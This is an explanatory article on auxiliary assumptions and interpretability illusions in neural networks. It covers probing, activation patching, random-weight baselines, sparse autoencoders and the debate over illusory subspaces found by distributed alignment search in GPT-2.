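# Auxiliary assumptions and illusions in neural network interpretability

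## What does an interpretability experiment take for granted?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. It exists because nobody writes a neural network's program by hand. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the resulting gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by examining the quantities a network computes on the way to its output.

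In an interpretability experiment, a researcher makes a claim about the inside of a network, works out what some measurement should show if the claim is right, and takes the measurement. Predicting the measurement requires background assumptions that the experiment doesn't test, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. Several attractive accounts of networks have failed because one such assumption was false, and in some of these cases researchers still disagree over whether the account was wrong or its critics were.

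### Activations, directions and two kinds of experiment

Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, called the layer's activation for the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as a(0) and every later stage as a(l) = f(a(l−1)). When a language model processes "the film was wonderful", its activation in layer 6 at the word "wonderful" might be a list of 768 numbers. A neuron is one position in the list, so "neuron 41 has the value 3.2 at 'wonderful'" describes a single entry.

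Researchers often look at combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. A direction is a list v with as many numbers as the activation, scaled so that their squares sum to one. The amount of an activation a along v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. With two neurons, if a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The direction (1, 0) gives the value of the first neuron, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction.

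In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. If layer 3 adds a vector pointing along v at the word "wonderful", that vector stays in the sum for layers 4, 5 and 6 to use, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

Interpretability researchers often use two experiments, probing and activation patching. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. For example, a researcher might record the layer 6 activations for a thousand film reviews and fit a weighted sum that is above zero for the favourable ones. Activation patching changes the network's computation while it runs. A researcher might store the layer 6 activation from "the film was wonderful", run the model on "the film was dreadful", replace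 the new layer 6 activation with the stored one, and check whether the continuation becomes favourable.

Probing and patching support different conclusions. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer. A successful patch shows that changing the layer changes the output on the prompts tested. Neither result alone shows that the layer is where the model computes whether a review is favourable.

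### No hypothesis meets a test alone

Consider an invented claim, H, that direction v in layer 6 encodes sentiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists a similar real finding, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found a sentiment direction for film reviews in GPT-2 Small and two other language models. H by itself does not imply any particular measurement result.

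The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. One of his examples, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, concerns polarised light. F. E. Neumann held that its vibrations run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, a particular arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration determines the light's brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by assuming that the average potential energy determines brightness instead. As Duhem argued, the experiment showed that at least one premise was wrong, but not which one.

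Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, puts the reasoning into a schema. With H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, it runs:

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not all of H, A₁, …, Aₙ are true.

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Leverrier tried the same approach with a small, similar-looking anomaly in Mercury's orbit and postulated a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist; the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

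Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extended the point from physics to all knowledge, including logic. It argues that statements about the world "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body", and that we can keep any of them by making drastic enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs. People now speak of the Duhem–Quine thesis, though Gillies treats the two positions as different. For interpretability, Duhem's more modest version is enough. He thought that some hypotheses in physics cannot be tested in isolation, and that scientists' good sense settles most disputes in practice.

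To apply the schema to H, suppose the predicted observation is that moving the "dreadful" sentence's activation along v, to the value it has for "wonderful", makes the continuation favourable. Deriving this prediction requires at least four auxiliaries: sentiment is the only relevant difference between the two sentences; later layers take sentiment from v in layer 6 and not from a copy at another word; no later component undoes the change; and the chosen measure of the output registers a change of tone. If the patch has no effect, it could be because any one of these is false. The third is a concern in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a network partly compensated for components that researchers had disabled, by an amount that varied from input to input.

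A probe can fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong property, even when the hypothesis being tested is right. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello and asked whether linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for black against white discs were only 62 to 75% accurate, which could have been taken to show that the network did not encode the board linearly. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99% in the fourth of seven layers. Relabelling can also protect a false hypothesis, because a researcher who may relabel without limit will never have to give it up.

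Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Interpretability researchers have access like the watchmaker's, since they can copy or overwrite every number in the network. This helps a great deal with checking individual assumptions, but a claim about what the numbers mean can still be tested only together with other assumptions.

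Duhem's argument is about failed predictions, but successful ones are the more common problem in interpretability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes Duhem's problem from another, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. Joshi and colleagues give an example close to H. A probe that classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy does not uniquely identify "the sentiment direction", because many directions may do about as well and the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with sentiment.

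### Useful tests with false assumptions

The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Duhem's case rests on a confusion. *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence* (Dethier 2018) distinguishes the assumptions needed to derive a prediction from those needed for the prediction to be evidence. *How to do Things With Theory* (Dethier 2019) argues at greater length from tests that worked even though an auxiliary assumption was false.

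In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, physicists tested Newton's theory of gravity with pendulums, using the formula a = 4π²l/T² to calculate the acceleration a from the pendulum's length l and period T. The formula is false because it ignores how widely the pendulum swings, but the error is negligible for small swings, so experimenters kept the swings small. In genetics, the Hardy–Weinberg model predicts how common each gene pairing will be in a population without natural selection. Biologists who suspect that selection favours carriers of two different variants compare the real population with the model. If they are right, the model's assumptions are false for that population, and the mismatch is evidence of selection. Dethier concludes that auxiliary assumptions, like thermometers, should be judged by whether they are reliable for the task at hand.

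For the sentiment claim, this relaxes one requirement and adds another. A researcher need only assume that a straight line is a good approximation of how the network encodes sentiment in layer 6, for the kind of text under study. But the researcher must also assume that a probe's accuracy would have been low if H were false. Deriving the prediction of high accuracy from H requires correct labels and enough data, but not this assumption. Without it, however, high accuracy is no evidence for H. If the favourable reviews in the dataset are also longer, for example, a direction that tracks length will pass the same test.

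Dethier also gives a formula for how doubts about an instrument should temper confidence in a result. With h for the hypothesis, d for the data and r for "the instrument is reliable":

P(h | d) = P(r) · P(h | d, r) + P(not r) · P(h)

In the second term, a result from an unreliable test leaves the probability of H unchanged. As an invented example, suppose that probability starts at 0.3, and that a reliable probe test comes out positive 90% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if H is false. A positive result raises the probability to 0.79 if the test is known to be reliable. If the test has only a 50% chance of being reliable, the formula gives 0.55. This is still too high if an unreliable test comes out positive whether or not H is true, as it does in a dataset where length and sentiment are correlated. A positive result is then also evidence that the test is unreliable, and the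 full calculation gives 0.43.

The comparison with thermometers has a limit. People know the range in which a thermometer works because they have checked it against other instruments and in other conditions. Interpretability researchers can similarly try a method on a network whose mechanism they already know, or compare it with a different method. But the networks with known mechanisms are mostly small ones made for the purpose, so applying the result to a large language model requires the further assumption that it holds there too.

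### Four assumptions

H assumes linear encoding. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in their activations, or as linear subspaces (the flat regions that several directions span). The strong version covers all the features a network uses, and the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples to the strong version, such as two language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because a single counterexample doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues also counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that many of them invoke the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

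A linear probe can succeed even when a model has no consistent direction for the concept being probed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes such a direction from linear separability, which many models show. For example, one flat boundary might separate good from bad film reviews, and a differently tilted one might separate good from bad restaurant reviews, without the two sharing a sentiment direction.

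Four assumptions do most of the work in the experiments that have provoked dispute:

- The dataset is representative. If it is not, a researcher will mistake a pattern in the chosen inputs for a fact about the network.
- Encoding is linear. If it is not, a linear method will miss the concept, or pick up one piece of a curved arrangement and present it as the whole.
- The network uses the information that a probe can decode. If it does not, the explanation will include a step that the network never takes.
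- An intervention reveals the network's normal mechanism. If it does not, the edit may itself create the effect that the researcher then reports as a discovery.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) name three other assumptions for activation patching alone, including that patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. They audited ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Their larger audit of thirty papers also found none, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, so it provides little evidence about what the full papers disclose.

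*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that supposedly empirical choices, such as how to divide a network into parts, can rest on unexamined ideas about what a good explanation is. It points out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Its best example of useful criticism concerns probes for whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell presented theirs as extracting a language model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes often picked up properties that only correlated with truth in the training data, and objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then addressed both objections experimentally. They built new datasets and intervened on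 the directions their own probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

### What makes an interpretation an illusion

An interpretability illusion is an account of a network that looks consistent but that further tests do not support. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the phrase in 2021 for neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and Makelov and colleagues used it in 2023 for a problem with patching. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reasons, so an illusion is plausible but not faithful.

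Calling an explanation an illusion therefore presupposes some idea of the true explanation, and people disagree about what that is. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition at issue. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. If they are right, an account that departs from somebody's preferred decomposition is illusory only if it also gets something wrong that it was meant to get right, such as what the network will do on new text or after a particular change.

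A test that exposes an illusion also relies on auxiliary assumptions. Showing that direction v stops tracking sentiment in legal contracts refutes H only if H was meant to cover contracts and contracts express sentiment.

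## Can a network's activations alone show what it represents?

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the sentences that give the neuron its highest values, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but that apparent meaning changed when the researchers used a different collection of text.

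"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" studies the 768-number activation from BERT's last layer that researchers often use as a summary of a whole sentence. It uses 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers, differ between corpora. Among the Quora questions, they ask what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. In the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only the Quora data could reasonably have concluded that neuron 221 represents questions about the meaning of songs.

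To find out how common this was, the researchers had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 neuron sets, 82% of the 33 random-direction sets and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four corpora, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

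The gap between 80% and 14% means that at least some of the patterns the annotators saw were real. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is a unit of meaning.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus, and can have little in common even though the direction is the same.

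This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist at all. The researchers suggest that they arise because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for neurons that annotators found meaningful (a mean score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are near the bottom of a scale that runs to 1, so the result is better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns than that they are the main source.

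Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. A few odd sentences could also have caused the illusion by topping the list for many neurons at once, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences did fill 48% of the top places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out that 1%, and even when they left out the most unusual 10%.

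They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere: from any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and that is all.

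BERT seems to have some global directions. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's value, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. They tested 915 words and word fragments that were common in all four corpora. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30% of the neuron–word pairs passed, against 1.7% expected by chance. In all four corpora at once, 1.9% passed. If the corpora were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.5%, the product of the four single-corpus rates, so some directions probably carry over. The words that passed most often were common words such as "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that these directions reflect grammar or style more than subject matter.

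The study covers one model and one activation per sentence, and the annotators judged only a few dozen directions. The researchers looked at earlier layers only informally. The study also does not rule out that neuron 221 tracks song meanings among Quora questions.

### Truth directions in current models

Training a probe uses a whole dataset instead of ten extreme sentences, but the result can depend on the dataset in the same way. Much recent work tests this on probes that separate true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their statements include simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France"), negations, claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country, and sums such as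 "37 + 15 = 52". They score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe trained on simple facts about cities was almost perfect on new facts of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A direction that tracks whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because adding "not" makes the mismatched pairs true. From the middle layers on, the probe handled negation well. A researcher who tested the probe only on simple facts at layer 7 would have seen excellent accuracy and wrongly concluded that it tracked truth.

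Some directions transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained only on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on average at layer 25 on the simple, negated and combined facts about cities. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this. But a probe trained on counting in lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore find the information in the longer lists, but along a different direction. Longer lists also make statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length affected the results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports similarly uneven results, with probes transferring well to simple logical variations and less well to question-answering benchmarks.

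A direction can even change its apparent meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and trained a probe to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". When they told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, to find a direction that would still identify factual answers after such prompts.

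They then gave the model two prewritten conversations, as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved direction still worked for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

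One reading is that the direction had always tracked what the model would assert in its current role, rather than truth. Two further results fit this. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories, which Gemma had supposedly written on request, caused much less change. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation. They tested only a few conversations, and a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the model showed little change. Scoring the consciousness questions also requires an assumption about the right answers, though the chakra questions are less open to this objection. Whatever its cause, the reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector, because the detector would be most useful in conversations that have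 gone astray.

### Could the probe have learned it by itself?

A flexible probe may learn a task largely on its own. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the network represents.

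Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on its second, but those on the second were substantially more selective. The choice between accuracy and selectivity therefore determines which layer appears to represent parts of speech better.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, scrambled labels in a related way. They predicted the properties that people associate with a word from BERT's embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them. On a dataset of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25, and the method's maximum was 0.27. The score fell to 0.10 with shuffled properties and to 0.01 with random numbers. A large part of the original score, but less than half, therefore came from the structure of the dataset.

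They also replaced only the category of each concept with a random one, so that a dog, say, might become a kind of tool. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. All the other properties were still correct, so the overall score is a poor test of whether BERT's embeddings contain information about categories, and the small drop doesn't show that they lack it.

### Untrained networks as a control

A researcher can also randomize the network's weights instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this check in general. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects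 similar cases from interpretability, in which a method produces a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. Since such a network has learned nothing, a method that explains it about as well as it explains the trained network has not given evidence of anything that training produced.

The paper turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, and calculates

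p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The paper applies the test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies in any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only in the middle layers.

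A third experiment trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained 38% after the last random layer. By its final layers, the trained network did clearly better than the copies, so training had added something beyond what the embeddings contained.

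Probes can succeed on random networks because random layers preserve much of their input. The words "excellent" and "awful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Its success shows that the information is present, but gives little support to the claim that the network learned to represent sentiment. Comparing a trained network with random copies can also miss real differences. The sentiment experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might well find a difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar problems for methods that intervene on a network, including some that can match a hypothesised algorithm to an untrained network.

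### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find directions without choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. To interpret a feature, researchers often have a language model read the passages where it is most active and write a description. They then check whether a model can use the description to predict where else the feature is active. The first step is the same as what Bolukbasi and colleagues did with neuron 221, except that a language model replaces the human annotators.

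*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. The researchers scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, and in many settings the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a further control, they fed a trained network random noise in place of word embeddings, and the scores were close to chance.

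The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words; one was active on phrases about economic development. The score did not reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues add that autoencoders may still find things in trained networks that random ones lack. They also cite two earlier studies with different results. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows in larger models, and that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse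 in the input, since most words appear rarely.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised parts of the autoencoder. They compared these autoencoders with normal ones, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 against the normal ones' 0.90 for the descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's factual statements.

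These figures somewhat overstate how well the random versions do. Most of the closest matches come from a version whose directions start random but can turn by up to about 37 degrees during training. That allows a lot of learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, well below the 0.72 to 0.74 from normal training. But on detecting concepts, fixed directions matched normal training at one setting, with 0.70 for both. With 73,728 directions to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

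In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial data lacked the correlations between features found in real activations, but the researchers expect that adding them would make the problem harder.

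### Information that the network doesn't use

A network may make no use of what a probe decodes, even if the probe works on several datasets, is selective, and does much better on the trained network than on random copies. A word embedding contains many facts about a word, and later layers can pass them along without using them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can pick up this unused information.

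Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test which information a network uses. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction it uses from the activations, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property. The network then continues from the altered activations. If its output gets worse, it was presumably relying on the property. Elazar and colleagues did this for several grammatical properties in BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. How accurately a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions worsened when they removed it. Because the method changes activations instead of only reading them, it also assumes that the removed directions carried nothing else that BERT needed.

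## Does changing an activation show how the network normally works?

Amnesic probing deletes a direction from the activations. Subspace patching keeps the direction but gives it the value it has on another input. Suppose a network has the activation a on one input, and the amount of a along a direction v is p. If the amount along v is p′ on another input, the researcher replaces a with

a + (p′ − p)v

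and lets the network continue. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Researchers rarely know v in advance, but they can learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS). They write a simple algorithm the network might be following and work out what the output should become if one of the algorithm's variables took its value from the other input. DAS then adjusts v, while keeping the network's weights fixed, to make patching along v produce that output. It can also learn several directions at once. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the algorithm's prediction.

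A high IIA shows that changing the activation along v controls the output in the predicted way. Researchers usually want to conclude that the network itself uses v to carry the variable. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that a patch can succeed even when the network does not use v this way.

### A patch that works through a dormant direction

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden state (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

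The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Directions that the next weights map to zero make up the weights' null space, and Makelov and colleagues call them causally disconnected. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

Next, we patch from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the amounts along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds the difference, (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), to (1, 0, 1). This gives a hidden state of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

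Patching the third neuron would also have given an output of 5, but after this patch the third neuron still has the value 1. The inputs give the first neuron different values, and the patch has turned that difference into a change in the second neuron. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries x.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real language model using indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, but the text stops before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between words, add a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came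 first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to pick the other name.

Each layer also contains an MLP, which processes each word position separately. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden ones and then maps these back to 768, so the null space of its output weights has at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task.

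Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. It averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely. A cut of 100% removes the preference, and a larger cut reverses it. On names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen, the average cuts were:

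| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its causally connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. It is also close to the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. The two columns are not quite comparable, because later components together can read every direction in the residual stream. For the residual stream, "connected" therefore means only the part that three particular heads can read.

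Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search in an MLP with random weights. They took the change that the patch caused in this MLP's output and added it to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. As with the random-network controls for probes, the MLP's training cannot explain this result. It suggests that the direction in the real MLP exists because the MLP sits between heads that write a signal and heads that read it.

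They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one of these directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that such patches are approximately equivalent to a known method of editing facts in a model's weights, so a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the fact.

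They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers computed at a word position passes through it. They also recommend checking a direction in other ways besides measuring its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice as one reason to trust its patching results.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

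Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, answered that these effects are discoveries about distributed representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word. Their main technical objection uses the toy network, where everyone agrees that the third neuron, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input. But this direction also has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test that counts against the MLP direction therefore also counts against a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

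This calculation leaves the connected part at its original length, which is less than one. If the researcher first rescales it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. For the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the connected part gives 2.6 without rescaling and also gives 5 with it. The rescaled outputs match because the toy network has a single output and therefore only one fully connected direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the connected parts of both directions lie along it. Both directions therefore fail the test without rescaling and pass it with rescaling.

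Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, so the objection doesn't show that the test used on GPT-2 rejects faithful directions. They also state that rescaling makes the illusory effect even larger, but in the toy network it removes the effect. The objection therefore exposes a gap in the original argument, because the rescaled test cannot detect the illusion in the example meant to explain it.

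A second objection is that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues also got 4% when they repeated the search, compared with about 70% in the residual stream, and they regard such a low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise using the percentage cut in the logit difference as a measure, because a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a cut of about 50%. GPT-2's preferences on this task are much stronger than in that example. For a typical prompt, a 46.7% cut reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1.

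Wu and colleagues' own results also make it hard to dismiss a component because its IIA is low. When they trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry it jointly. A single component can therefore matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues give this reason for using the logit difference.

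The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Nothing shows that it would work for other facts. The GPT-2 Small experiment does not have this problem.

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

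### A created pathway or a broken cancellation

The toy network can also be described in a way that makes the supposedly illusory direction real. This description replaces the first two neurons with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. On an input x, the hidden state's component along the first direction contributes x to the output, its component along the second contributes −x, and the third neuron contributes x, so the network computes x − x + x. Under this description, the patch changes a real copy of x from 1 to 5 but leaves the term that normally cancels it at −1, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

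Both descriptions agree on every possible input and patch. The same ambiguity affects GPT-2. The patch may create a pathway through an MLP that plays no part in the task, or the MLP may contain two subspaces that both carry the position of the repeated name and normally cancel. In the second case, patching the whole MLP would change both subspaces at once and have little effect, as the experiment found.

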